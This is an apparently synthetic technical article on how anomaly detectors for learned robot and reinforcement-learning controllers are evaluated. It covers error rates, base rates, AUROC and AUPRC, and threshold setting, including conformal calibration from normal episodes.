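# Evaluating anomaly detectors for learned controllers: error rates, thresholds and the number of training runs

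## What the detector does and how its errors are counted

A learned controller, or policy, is a trained model, usually a neural network, that maps observations to actions to control a robot, a vehicle or a simulated system. Engineers train it rather than write its rules by hand, often using reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm adjusts the network towards actions that earn reward. Training gives no assurance about how the controller will behave in conditions that training didn't include. If a sensor fails or a motor sticks, the network keeps producing actions, which may be bad ones. An anomaly detector is a second program that runs alongside the controller, computes how unusual the current data look, and raises an alarm when they look too unusual. The alarm may stop the robot, call a human operator or hand control to a simpler, safer program.

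### A lunar lander with a broken sensor

LunarLander is a standard simulation in which a small craft has to settle on a landing pad. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) used it in *OOD-RL-Bench* to compare eight detectors. Their policy is a network that receives eight numbers at every timestep: the craft's horizontal and vertical position, its velocity in each direction, its tilt, its rate of turn, and two flags for whether each leg touches the ground. The policy then fires the left, main or right engine or does nothing. A training run is one complete training of such a network from its own random seed, and it yields one policy. Theirs took 210,000 simulated steps. A run from another seed would yield a policy that flies somewhat differently. An episode, which roboticists often call a rollout, is one attempt at the landing by one policy, and here it lasts at most 500 timesteps.

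A third of the way through, at timestep 166, the researchers introduce a fault. In the version that imitates a failing sensor, each of the eight readings drops to zero at random from then on. They make this change in the recording after the flight, so it doesn't affect how the craft lands. They apply engine faults during the flight, because those alter where the craft goes. Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, had earlier fed the corrupted readings to the policy itself, using sensors that went dead, read wrong by a constant factor or drifted. In both designs the researchers planted the fault, so they know exactly which timesteps are anomalous, as they must to count a detector's errors.

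The detector assigns each timestep an anomaly score, a single number that is higher when the timestep is more suspicious. It raises an alarm when the score exceeds the threshold.

### Where the score comes from

Perhaps the oldest method measures distance from normal. The detector's designer records some clean flights and computes the average reading μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which holds how much each reading varies and how the readings vary together. A new reading x then scores

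(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ),

usually with a small constant added to Σ to keep the arithmetic stable. With only one sensor this comes down to the squared number of standard deviations from the mean, so an altitude three standard deviations from its average scores 9.

Other detectors use a model trained on clean flights to forecast the next state from the current state and the action. The score is the gap between the forecast and the actual next state. The version in *OOD-RL-Bench*, a probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM), draws many forecasts from several networks and takes the smallest squared gap. A related method also trains several forecasting networks, each on a different resample of the data, but scores how far their forecasts spread around their mean, so it can produce a high score before the next state is observed.

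A probe is a small model that turns the policy's internal activations, the numbers passing between its layers, into a score. *SAFE* (2025) applies one to vision-language-action models, which are large networks that steer a robot from camera images and a written instruction. In one variant, the probe outputs a number between 0 and 1 at each step and adds these up over the episode. *SAFE* trains the probe on rollouts labelled as successes or failures, whereas the three methods above need only normal flights. A detector can also use activations without failure labels. *VLA-FAIL* (2026), for example, applies the distance formula above to the activations of the policy's last layer.

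Most detectors combine scores from several time steps before comparing them with the threshold. Many detectors for robot policies use a running total from the start of the episode, as *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes for nearly all the methods it compares. Others average the scores over a short recent window. Both methods reduce the effect of a single odd reading and increase that of a lasting fault, but they delay detection somewhat.

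### The two errors

Suppose a fleet of landers flies 1,000 episodes, and 20 of them (2%) contain a fault. Each episode either contains a fault or doesn't, and the detector either raises an alarm or doesn't, which gives four possible outcomes.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty episode | 18 true positives | 2 false negatives (misses) | 20 |
| Normal episode | 49 false positives (false alarms) | 931 true negatives | 980 |
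| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of normal cases that set off an alarm, which in the table is 49 out of 980, or 5%. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of faulty cases that set off no alarm, here 2 out of 20, or 10%. The true positive rate (TPR), also called recall or detection rate, is one minus the FNR, or 90%. Each case in this table is an episode, but a case could also be a timestep or a whole policy. This choice changes the rates a great deal, so a rate is hard to interpret unless its author says what counts as a case. "Faulty" also needs a definition, because some detectors look for broken parts and others for tasks that end in failure. A lander that touches down safely with a dead sensor, as may well happen, is faulty only under the first definition.

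Precision, the share of alarms that are real, is calculated from the alarm column instead. Here it is 18 out of 67, or about 27%. Although the detector catches nine faults in ten and rarely raises an alarm on a normal flight, nearly three quarters of its alarms are false.

The reason is that normal flights outnumber faulty ones by 49 to 1, so a small share of the many exceeds a large share of the few. Bayes' theorem gives the general form. If π is the proportion of cases that are faulty, the base rate, then

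precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR).

By the same formula, cutting the FPR from 5% to 1% would raise precision from 27% to about 65%, whereas catching every fault would raise it only to 29%.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked this out for software that searches computer logs for break-ins. He assumed a million log records a day and two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even a detector that flags all twenty of those records needs an FPR of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At an FPR of one in 1,000, only about 2% are real. A robot that computes a score ten times a second produces 864,000 scores a day, so a detector that treats each score as a separate case has much the same problem. Axelsson found no experiments on how many false alarms a security officer will tolerate, so he drew on studies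 of power stations, paper mills and ships. He concluded that most operators would have stopped trusting a device long before half its alarms were false.

The base rate also explains why a detector can look much better in the laboratory than in service. For its robot experiments, *SAFE* collected 30 successful and 30 failed rollouts for each of 13 tasks. On a test set where half the rollouts are failures, the detector in the table above would have a precision of 95%, with the same FPR and FNR. Balanced test sets measure the two error rates efficiently, but precision measured on one does not carry over to a fleet in which faults are rare.

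Faults are not always rare, however. *SAFE* cites success rates of 80–90% for current robot policies on familiar tasks and 30–60% on unfamiliar ones. The base-rate problem is worst for controllers that work well, whereas a 5% FPR is a minor nuisance if a robot fails at half its tasks.

### Moving the threshold

Raising the threshold lowers the FPR because fewer normal flights reach it, but fewer faulty flights reach it too. Lowering the threshold does the opposite. For a given set of scores, moving the threshold to reduce one error either increases the other or leaves it unchanged. Which error matters more depends on what the alarm triggers. A miss would be more serious on a surgical robot than in *Neural Fidelity Calibration for Informative Sim-to-Real Adaptation* (2025), where an alarm starts a round of retraining. There, a miss delays a useful update, while a false alarm wastes a round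 and can make the policy worse.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the trade-off between detecting faults and raising false alarms across all thresholds. It plots the TPR on the vertical axis against the FPR on the horizontal axis, with one point for each threshold. For example, three faulty episodes might score 9, 7 and 4, and four normal ones 5, 3, 2 and 1. A threshold of 10 raises no alarms, so the curve starts in the bottom left corner, where both rates are zero. At a threshold of 6, the detector catches two of the three faults with no false alarms, so the curve rises vertically to a TPR of 67%. At 4.5, one normal episode also triggers an alarm, and the curve moves right to an FPR of 25%. At 3.5, the detector catches the last fault, and the curve rises to the top edge. Lower thresholds move it along the top to the right-hand corner, where every episode triggers an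 alarm. A perfect detector's curve goes up the left edge and then across the top. If the scores are unrelated to faults, the curve follows the diagonal, apart from random variation. The area under the curve (AUROC) summarizes it in one number.

The shape of a real curve depends on how hard the fault is to detect. One experiment in *OOD-RL-Bench* multiplied every movement of the lander by a constant after timestep 166. With a factor of 2.2, a threshold low enough for PEDM to catch 95% of the anomalous timesteps also flagged 17% of normal ones. With a factor of 1.15, the threshold needed to catch 95% flagged 70% of normal ones. The detector and the policy were the same in both cases. An FNR therefore applies to a particular fault at a particular strength, and one quoted for "anomalies" in general is not very informative.

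The threshold also affects when an alarm comes. PEDM had the best average AUROC of the eight detectors, but its threshold was set at the highest score seen on held-out normal flights. Its alarms came on average 272 timesteps after the fault, out of a possible 334, which would often have been too late to help.

### Four uses of data

Building and testing a detector requires four sets of episodes. The fitting set determines the detector's model of normal behavior, which may be the μ and Σ of the distance formula or the weights of a forecasting network. The validation set is for choosing between models or settings, such as how many timesteps to average over. The calibration set is only for setting the threshold, and the test set is only for the final measurement. The names vary, which causes some confusion. For example, Keevers (2020), in *Uniform Calibration of Anomaly Detectors with Multiple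 Sub-Classes for Robust Performance*, sets the threshold on what he calls the validation set.

*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, a later study by the LunarLander group (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), uses separate episodes for each of these purposes. For each policy, the researchers flew 30 clean episodes for fitting, 20 to learn how the normal score changes during a flight, 20 to set the threshold and 20 for the test, all from separate random seeds. They needed no validation set to choose the averaging window because they had fixed it in advance. They set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the calibration scores, and about 5% of timesteps on clean flights set off an alarm, as intended.

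Setting the threshold on the training flights would make it too low, because a forecasting network fits those flights better than new ones and so gives them lower scores. New normal flights would then set off more alarms than planned. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) avoids this by splitting its normal data at random into two halves, one to build the detector and one to set the threshold. Testing on the calibration flights would be worse still. The threshold is the 95th percentile of their scores, so the measured FPR would be 5% by construction, whatever the rate on new normal flights.

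Sharing data between validation and calibration does less obvious harm. Keevers points out that a threshold is one number, which leaves little room for overfitting. *SAFE* uses the same rollouts, from tasks included in the detector's training, to tune its settings, report performance on those tasks and calibrate the threshold. Its results on those tasks may therefore be somewhat optimistic. Its results on unfamiliar tasks are more trustworthy because those tasks played no part in the tuning. Some thresholds also come with mathematical guarantees, but the standard argument in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) assumes that the calibration data are independent of any data used to develop the score.

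Whole episodes have to go to one side of the data split or the other, because neighbouring timesteps are nearly identical. If a score averages the last 20 timesteps, two consecutive scores share 19 of them. *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026) gives a more extreme case, in which windows of 700 sensor samples advance one sample at a time, so consecutive windows overlap by 99.86%. Splitting such windows at random puts a near-duplicate of almost every test window into the training data. In the same paper, advancing the window by 100 samples instead of 2 lowered median precision by 0.256, though part of the drop came from having less training data.

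Even a properly separated test set becomes a calibration set if a researcher looks at the test result, adjusts the threshold and tests again on the same data. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) calls this test-set erosion and recommends using fresh data once it has happened.

### Three views

Researchers who agree on these definitions still disagree about how to treat the threshold. Some think a detector should be judged by how well its scores rank faulty cases above normal ones over all thresholds, because the right threshold depends on the user. Others would set the threshold from held-out successful episodes alone, to hold the FPR near a chosen level, and then measure how many failures the detector catches. *ReAP* (2026) does this for robot policies. A third group would set the threshold from known failures as well as successes. One procedure in *EqC* (2026) picks the threshold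 with the largest TPR minus FPR on a tenth of the rollouts and tests it on the rest.

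## Judging a detector by ranking, without a threshold

Researchers who judge detectors by ranking want to measure the quality of the score separately from the user's choice of threshold. Error rates at a single threshold are of little use to a reader who weighs false alarms and missed anomalies differently, and a badly chosen threshold can make a good score look poor.

PEDM was the best-ranked detector on the lunar lander, but it had a delay of 272 timesteps. Mittag and colleagues traced the delay to the threshold, which was the maximum normal score. In their later study of six simulated tasks, they used the 95th percentile instead, and PEDM's average delay was 12.5 timesteps. The comparison is rough because the tasks and faults also differed. Still, anyone who had judged PEDM by its delay in the first study would probably have rejected a good score because of a bad threshold.

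Ranking measures also need no calibration episodes. They depend only on the order of the scores, so a researcher can compare a squared distance with a log-probability without converting either, and can compare results from several papers. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) reviewed work on anomaly detection for image classifiers in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* and found that every work they reviewed included AUROC.

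### Counting pairs

AUROC is easier to understand as a count of pairs than as an area. Take the seven episodes from the previous section: three faulty ones that scored 9, 7 and 4, and four normal ones that scored 5, 3, 2 and 1. They form 3 × 4 = 12 pairs of one faulty and one normal episode. The faulty episode scores higher in 11 of them, and the exception is the 4 against the 5. AUROC is therefore 11/12, or 0.917. In general,

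AUROC = (pairs in which the faulty case scores higher + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs.

The area under the curve is also 11/12 (¼ × 2/3 + ¾ × 1), because the curve has a height of 2/3 over the first quarter of the horizontal axis and 1 over the rest.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not on the distances between them. This makes it easy to compare across detectors, but it hides how precisely a user must set the threshold. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues illustrated this with score distributions for two imaginary detectors, both with a perfect AUROC. One left a wide gap between normal and anomalous scores, so almost any threshold in the middle would work. The other left hardly any gap, so a slightly misplaced threshold would cause many errors. They proposed a measure that penalizes the second detector by plotting the FPR and the FNR against the threshold and averaging the areas under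 the two curves. However, this measure requires scores between 0 and 1 and changes if someone rescales them, so it loses some of AUROC's comparability.

### The precision-recall area

The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall (the TPR). The area under it (AUPRC) is the average precision as recall goes from 0 to 1. As the threshold drops, the detector catches the three faults in the seven episodes one at a time. Precision is 1/1 at the first fault, 2/2 at the second, and 3/4 at the third, because by then the normal episode that scored 5 has also set off an alarm. The average of these three precisions is 0.917, which happens to equal the AUROC.

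If there were ten normal episodes at each of the scores 5, 3, 2 and 1, AUROC would stay at 11/12, because each copy ranks the same way against the faulty episodes. But catching the last fault would now mean ten false alarms, precision there would fall to 3/13, and AUPRC would drop to 0.74. An AUPRC is also hard to interpret without the share of faulty cases, because a random score has an AUPRC roughly equal to that share, which is 43% in the small set and 7% in the large one, whereas its AUROC is 0.5 on any test set.

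*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) rejects, as a general rule, the common advice to prefer AUPRC over AUROC when anomalies are rare. It shows that AUPRC can unduly reward improvements in subpopulations where positive cases are more frequent, which in a fleet might be the robots that break down most. *Resolving power* (2023) gives a narrower reason to use AUPRC. If one detector's ROC curve lies above another's throughout, AUROC and AUPRC rank the two detectors the same way. The rankings can differ only when the curves cross, and AUPRC then favors the detector that does better at low FPRs. AUPRC therefore suits a user who can tolerate few false alarms, though estimates of it are imprecise when the test set is small and has few anomalies.

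### FPR at 95% TPR

FPR at 95% TPR seems more practical than an area under a curve, because it describes a single threshold. To compute it, a researcher lowers the threshold until the detector catches 95% of the anomalous test cases, then measures the share of normal cases that score above the threshold. A random score gives about 95%, and a perfect one gives zero.

The researcher sets the threshold using the scores of labelled anomalies in the test set. An engineer about to deploy a robot can't do this because the faults haven't happened yet. The threshold also changes with the fault. In the LunarLander benchmark, Mittag and colleagues recomputed it for every anomalous episode and then averaged the resulting FPRs. The 17% of normal timesteps flagged under a strong change in dynamics and the 70% flagged under a weak one therefore come from different thresholds, but a real lander would have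 to use a single threshold.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested ODIN, a published detector, on a classifier trained on a standard set of small photographs. They fixed the threshold so that ODIN flagged 5% of normal images. At that threshold, it missed 4.3% of the images from one unfamiliar dataset (AUROC 0.991), 11.4% from another (0.979) and 50.9% from a third (0.899). It missed half the anomalies in the third dataset even though many readers would call an AUROC of 0.90 good.

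The name "FPR at 95% TPR" is also ambiguous. *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2018) treats normal images as the positive class, so "95% TPR" means that 95% of normal images pass, and the "FPR" is the share of anomalous images that also pass. In the terms used for robots, this is the miss rate at a 5% false alarm rate. Its threshold comes from normal data, which an engineer does have. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found both versions in the literature under the same name, and some papers that don't define it.

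### From PEDM to DEEDEE

Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, introduced PEDM and helped make AUROC the usual measure for reinforcement-learning detectors. They trained policies for four simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart (Cartpole), running (HalfCheetah), pushing with an arm (Pusher) and reaching with an arm (Reacher). For each kind of disturbance, they ran 100 episodes and disturbed the system from a random moment onward, for instance by changing the robot's mass or adding an outside force. They labelled every transition before that moment normal and every later one anomalous. Because the anomalous transitions always come later in the episode, a score that rises during every episode, even without a disturbance, inflates AUROC. Under severe disturbances, PEDM's AUROC was between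 0.85 and 0.96, depending on the task. Under minor ones, mostly changes of about 1%, it was between 0.47 and 0.58, close to chance. Haider and colleagues accepted this because the minor disturbances barely affected the policy's reward.

Haider and colleagues recognized that AUROC was only "a theoretical measure", so they also tested three thresholds based on clean data alone: the mean validation score, the maximum, and 1.5 times the maximum. They judged these by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. On HalfCheetah, where PEDM's AUROC was 0.93, F1 was 0.83 with the mean, 0.60 with the maximum and 0.53 with 1.5 times the maximum. On Cartpole, the maximum did better than the mean, with an F1 of 0.92 compared with 0.62. They attributed this difference to episode length. They used five validation episodes for each task, which came to 5,000 timesteps on HalfCheetah but at most 1,000 on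 the others, and the maximum of a larger sample tends to be more extreme. The AUROC did not show that using the maximum as the threshold would work on Cartpole but do badly on HalfCheetah.

In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) objected that AUROC scores "do not yield a decision rule". They kept AUROC but added detection time, the average number of steps before the detector declares an episode anomalous. They counted an episode without an alarm as taking the maximum number of steps, about 200.

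Their main experiments used a subtle fault. They trained each policy with random noise that was independent from one step to the next. At a random moment the noise became correlated over time but no stronger, much as a smudge on a lens causes the same error repeatedly. Their detector, DEXTER, computes a large set of statistics from the last ten readings of each sensor and scores how easily random splits of the data isolate these statistics from those of normal windows. A second version, DEXTER+C, keeps a running sum. At each step it adds the current score minus the average normal score, and it resets the sum to zero whenever it would turn negative. To set the threshold, they recorded the highest sum in each held-out normal episode and took the 99th percentile, aiming for false alarms in 1% of normal episodes. They built PEDM+C in the same way.

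With correlated noise on the Cartpole readings, DEXTER did better than PEDM on both measures. Its AUROC was 0.81–0.93, compared with 0.51–0.62 for PEDM, and DEXTER+C needed 13 to 23 steps, compared with 79 to 199 for PEDM+C. The two measures disagreed on the severe disturbances that Haider and colleagues had designed for Reacher.

| Severe disturbance on Reacher | PEDM: AUROC | PEDM+C: steps to alarm | DEXTER: AUROC | DEXTER+C: steps to alarm |
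|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions scaled | 0.95 | 197 | 0.69 | 53 |
| Noise on actions | 0.99 | 53 | 0.62 | 130 |
| Constant added to actions | 0.98 | 192 | 0.66 | 66 |
| Body mass changed | 0.56 | 201 | 0.73 | 52 |
| Outside force | 0.98 | 201 | 0.69 | 55 |

In three of the five rows, PEDM ranked transitions almost perfectly but almost never raised an alarm. Nasvytis and colleagues don't explain this. The more likely of two possible causes is that a few normal episodes with large forecasting errors set the threshold too high for the running sum to reach. The other is that Nasvytis and colleagues reported whichever was larger, AUROC or one minus AUROC. A score that was low for anomalies would then look excellent but never push the running sum over the threshold. However, Haider and colleagues made no such adjustment and still found an average AUROC of 0.90 for PEDM on Reacher, so the score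 is probably higher for anomalies.

A detector that raises an alarm immediately in every episode gets a perfect detection time. On Reacher, two methods borrowed from statistics nearly always raised an alarm within the first few steps, but their AUROCs were only 0.51 to 0.53. Detection times therefore need a measured FPR beside them, and the tables in the DEXTER paper have none. The 1% FPR is only a target, and the detector may well miss it. In the published pseudocode, the sum used to set the threshold never resets to zero, while the sum used in deployment does. Resetting can only make a sum higher, so false alarms could be more frequent than planned.

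Mittag and colleagues later reported the missing figure. They used ten policies per task because an AUROC from one or two policies is uncertain. DEXTER and a plain forecasting network both flagged about 5% of normal timesteps. Their AUROCs were almost the same, 0.905 and 0.911, but DEXTER took 46 steps to raise an alarm and the forecasting network took 12. The paper's main results are still AUROC, AUPRC and FPR at 95% TPR.

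In *DEEDEE*, Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025) replaced DEXTER's hundreds of statistics with two, the average of a window and the similarity of its last reading to the earlier ones. Training took about 2 seconds instead of 20 minutes. AUROC is their only measure of detection. They mention a version with a running sum, DEEDEE+C, but give no detection times. Their figures for the older detectors under correlated noise match those in the DEXTER paper to two decimals, so the results are easy to compare. But the "accuracy" gain of about 5% in the abstract appears to be a difference in AUROC. In the twelve settings with correlated noise on the sensor readings, the average AUROC rose from 0.806 to 0.855. DEEDEE therefore ordered more pairs correctly, but this doesn't show that an alarm would be right 5% more often.

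### Two detectors with the same AUROC

Suppose two detectors each score 1,000 normal flights and 100 faulty ones. Detector A scores 90 of the faulty flights above every normal flight and the other 10 below every normal flight. Detector B scores all 100 faulty flights above 900 of the normal ones, but below the 100 normal flights with the roughest landings. For both detectors, if we pair each faulty flight with each normal flight, the faulty flight has the higher score in 90% of the pairs.

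| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| TPR at an FPR of 1% | 90% | 0% |
| FPR at 95% TPR | 100% | 10% |
| Miss rate at an FPR of 5% | 10% | 100% |
| AUPRC | 0.91 | 0.31 |

An operator who can tolerate false alarms on 1% of normal flights should choose A, because B would catch no faults at that rate. If a missed fault would destroy the craft and false alarms do little harm, B is the better choice, because it catches every fault at an FPR of 10%. B also has the better FPR at 95% TPR, since A can't reach 95% without flagging every normal flight. Image researchers sometimes use the same name for the miss rate at a 5% FPR, and A does better on that measure.

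Researchers who prefer ranking measures can use a partial AUROC, which covers only the part of the curve that matters to them. It is the area under the curve between an FPR of zero and some limit, such as 1%. Dividing this area by the width of that range gives the average TPR within it, which is 0.90 for A, zero for B and 0.005 for a random score. This solves the problem in the table, but somebody has to choose the limit, which brings back part of the decision about how bad each kind of error is that AUROC was supposed to avoid. With a 1% limit and 1,000 normal flights, only the ten highest-scoring normal flights affect the result, and with 20 normal flights an FPR between zero and 5% can't occur. A partial AUROC also gives the operator no threshold, so the objection of Nasvytis and colleagues still applies.

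### How much an area guarantees

The full area guarantees very little at a low FPR. If a detector has a TPR of t at an FPR of f, its curve can be no higher than t to the left of f and no higher than 1 to the right. The area is then at most f × t + (1 − f), which rearranges to

t ≥ 1 − (1 − AUROC) / f.

At an FPR of 1%, an AUROC of 0.995 guarantees a TPR of at least 50%, but an AUROC of 0.99 or below doesn't guarantee any minimum TPR above zero. PEDM's best average AUROC under severe disturbances was 0.96. Most real detectors will do better than this worst case, but the AUROC doesn't show by how much. A low AUROC also doesn't prove that a detector is useless. A detector that scored half the faulty flights above every normal flight and the other half below every normal flight would have an AUROC of 0.5, the same as chance, but could still catch half the faults without false alarms.

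AUROC is still useful during development for comparing many candidate scores on the same data before choosing a threshold. The comparison is most convincing when one detector's ROC curve lies above the other's throughout, because that detector is then at least as good however the user weighs false alarms against missed anomalies. A paper should print the curves as well as the areas, because the areas alone don't show whether the curves cross. Claims about how often a detector will interrupt a healthy robot, or how soon it will catch a failing one, need a threshold that the researchers fixed before they saw the test anomalies.

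## Setting the threshold from normal episodes alone

Before a robot goes into service, its engineers can record as many normal episodes as they have time for, but they usually have few or no failures. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, point out that producing failures on purpose can endanger the robot and its surroundings. Failures also vary a lot. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, trained a simulated arm to put a square nut on a peg. Sometimes the arm never picked up the nut, sometimes the nut slipped out of the gripper early or late, and sometimes it ended up tilted on the peg. A threshold tuned to catch dropped nuts might miss tilted ones.

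Normal episodes are much more alike than failures, so engineers can use them to predict how often a detector will interrupt a robot that is working normally, and set the threshold to keep that rate tolerable. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) bounds only the false positive rate, partly because a system that often raises false alarms is impractical to use. Similarly, in a standard hypothesis test, the researcher fixes the false positive rate in advance and hopes the test has enough power to find real effects.

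### Maxima, percentiles and standard deviations

The simplest rule sets the threshold at the highest score in the calibration set. The HalfCheetah results suggested that this score tends to rise as engineers add episodes. The rule also depends on one episode, so a single rough landing could set the threshold for a whole fleet of landers.

A percentile is steadier, and it lets the engineer choose the FPR. The engineer also has to decide whether to take the percentile over timesteps or over episodes. A threshold set at a percentile of timestep scores, like the one Mittag and colleagues used, can still interrupt most flights, because the few normal timesteps that exceed it may be spread among them. To control the share of interrupted episodes, the engineer needs one score per episode. The natural choice is the highest, because an episode sets off an alarm exactly when its highest score exceeds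 the threshold. Nasvytis and colleagues used the 99th percentile of these maxima.

Another common rule sets the threshold a few standard deviations above the mean score. If the scores follow a normal distribution, 5% of them lie more than 1.645 standard deviations above the mean and 0.13% lie more than three above it. But many anomaly scores are squared distances or sums of errors, which tend to have a long upper tail. In an exponential distribution, for example, 1.8% of scores lie more than three standard deviations above the mean, about 14 times as many as in a normal distribution. Cantelli's inequality guarantees that at most 1/(1 + c²) of the scores in any distribution lie c or more standard deviations above the mean. Guaranteeing an FPR of at most 5% therefore requires a threshold 4.36 standard deviations above the mean, which is needlessly strict for most scores. The inequality also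 requires the true mean and standard deviation, and twenty flights give only rough estimates of them.

### The conformal threshold

Conformal prediction is a family of methods that rely on the ranks of held-out scores, so the shape of the distribution doesn't matter. To set a detector's threshold, an engineer chooses a tolerable FPR, a, and records n clean calibration episodes. The engineer keeps only the highest score from each episode, sorts these n maxima from lowest to highest, and sets the threshold at the one with rank

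k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − a)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.

Suppose nine clean lander flights have maxima of 2.1, 2.4, 2.6, 2.9, 3.0, 3.3, 3.7, 4.2 and 5.8, and the engineer will accept false alarms on 20% of normal flights. Then k = 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the threshold is the eighth score, 4.2. The nine scores leave ten gaps, from below 2.1 to above 5.8, and the maximum of the next clean flight must fall into one of them. If the ten flights are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the new flight's maximum is equally likely to have any rank among the ten, so each gap has a probability of one in ten. Only the two gaps above 4.2 lead to an alarm, so the probability of a false alarm is 20%.

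The general proof is the same. The new maximum takes each of the n + 1 possible ranks with probability 1/(n + 1). It exceeds the threshold only if its rank is k + 1 or higher, and there are n + 1 − k such ranks. Therefore

P(false alarm) = (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1) = 1 − k/(n + 1) ≤ a,

because k is at least (n + 1)(1 − a). Ties can only lower this probability, since a score equal to the threshold doesn't set off an alarm.

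The proof requires no assumption about the detector's quality or the distribution of its scores, but the engineer has to fix the scoring method before looking at the calibration flights. The proof fails if new flights differ systematically from the calibration flights, as they may on a new task or after retraining.

The rank k can't be larger than n, because there are only n scores, so n must be at least 1/a − 1. An FPR of 5% therefore needs at least 19 clean episodes, and an FPR of 1% needs at least 99. With 18 episodes and a target of 5%, k would be 19, and the only way to guarantee the target is to set the threshold at infinity and never raise an alarm. With 19 episodes, the conformal threshold is the highest score. The maximum rule is thus also a conformal threshold, with an average FPR of 1/(n + 1).

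### What a single calibration gives

The guarantee holds on average over many possible calibration sets. An engineer calibrates once and may use the same threshold for months, so the FPR of that one threshold is what matters in practice.

For continuous scores, the distribution of this FPR follows from the ranks. Replace each calibration maximum with the share of all normal flights that would score higher. These shares behave like n random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the share that belongs to the threshold is its FPR. The kth lowest score has the (n + 1 − k)th lowest share. Since the jth lowest of n uniform numbers follows a Beta(j, n + 1 − j) distribution, the FPR follows

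Beta(n + 1 − k, k).

Its mean is (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1), the same value as in the rank proof.

With 20 episodes and a target of 5%, k is 20, so the threshold is the highest calibration score. Its FPR exceeds x only if none of the 20 calibration flights is in the highest-scoring fraction x of normal flights, which has probability (1 − x)²⁰. The average FPR is 4.8%, but 36% of calibrations give an FPR above 5%, and one in twenty gives an FPR above 13.9%. For the fleet in the first section, with its 980 normal flights, the average would be 47 false alarms, but one calibration in twenty would give more than 136.

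| Calibration episodes | Rank used for a 5% target | Average FPR | FPR exceeded by one calibration in twenty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20th | 4.8% | 13.9% |
| 50 | 49th | 3.9% | 9.1% |
| 99 | 95th | 5.0% | 9.0% |
| 500 | 476th | 5.0% | 6.7% |

The row for 50 episodes looks good partly because rounding up makes the threshold higher than necessary. An engineer who wants 95% confidence that the threshold in use has an FPR of at most 5% can set it to the highest score from at least 59 normal episodes, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just below 0.05. With 59 episodes, the average FPR is 1.7%, but the higher threshold will miss more failures.

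### Leaving out the correction

The "+ 1" in the formula for k is easy to overlook. With 20 flights and a target of 10%, the obvious choice is the 18th score, because 90% of the calibration scores are at or below it. But its average FPR is 3/21, or 14.3%. The conformal rule takes the 19th score, which gives 9.5%. In general, a threshold at rank n(1 − a) has an average FPR of

a + (1 − a)/(n + 1).

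For a target false-alarm rate of 10%, the excess is about 0.2 percentage points with 500 episodes and 8 points with ten. The correction therefore matters most on real robots, where episodes tend to be few because each one takes time and an operator.

*Robot-WATCHDOG* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) uses the uncorrected quantile and treats the resulting level as approximate. Xu and colleagues also describe an uncorrected quantile. In their largest simulated experiments they computed it from 523 to 693 successful episodes, so omitting the correction made almost no difference. On real robots they had only 10 to 23. With ten episodes, even a threshold set at the highest score has an average FPR of 1/11, or 9.1%.

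Agia and colleagues give the corrected formula in their proof, but they can't have used it on their real robot. They calibrated at the 95th percentile with ten episodes, which would have made the corrected threshold infinite, yet their detector raised alarms. Even if they used the highest of the ten scores as the threshold, one calibration in twenty would give an FPR above 25.9%. Römer and colleagues averaged their results over ten target levels from 1% to 10%. Their two real tasks had ten calibration episodes each, which is enough for a guarantee only at the 10% level.

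### A threshold that changes during the episode

A constant threshold has to be above the normal scores at every stage of the episode. If a lander's score is usually about 1 during the descent and 5 at touchdown, the threshold must be above 5, so a fault that raises the score to 4 in mid-descent goes undetected. A functional band avoids this because it changes over the episode to follow the score's usual course.

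To build one, the engineer divides the clean calibration episodes into two groups. The first group supplies the mean score at each timestep, μ(t), and a scale, s(t). For each episode in the second group, the engineer finds the largest scaled excess over the mean at any timestep:

D = maximum over t of (score(t) − μ(t)) / s(t).

The engineer then sorts these values, takes the one with the conformal rank, h, and sets the threshold at

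μ(t) + h × s(t).

A new episode crosses this threshold at some timestep exactly when its D exceeds h. The rank proof therefore applies to D, and the bound covers the whole episode, however many timesteps it has. Only episodes in the second group count towards n, so a target of 5% needs 19 episodes in that group, in addition to those used for the mean.

FAIL-Detect, the system of Xu and colleagues, uses one of two scales. A constant scale keeps the band's upper edge at a fixed distance from the mean. The other scale is the largest deviation from the mean at each timestep, excluding the most extreme episodes, so the band is wider where normal scores vary most. The formula printed in their appendix presumably contains a misprint, because it subtracts the score from the mean, which would measure drops in the score.

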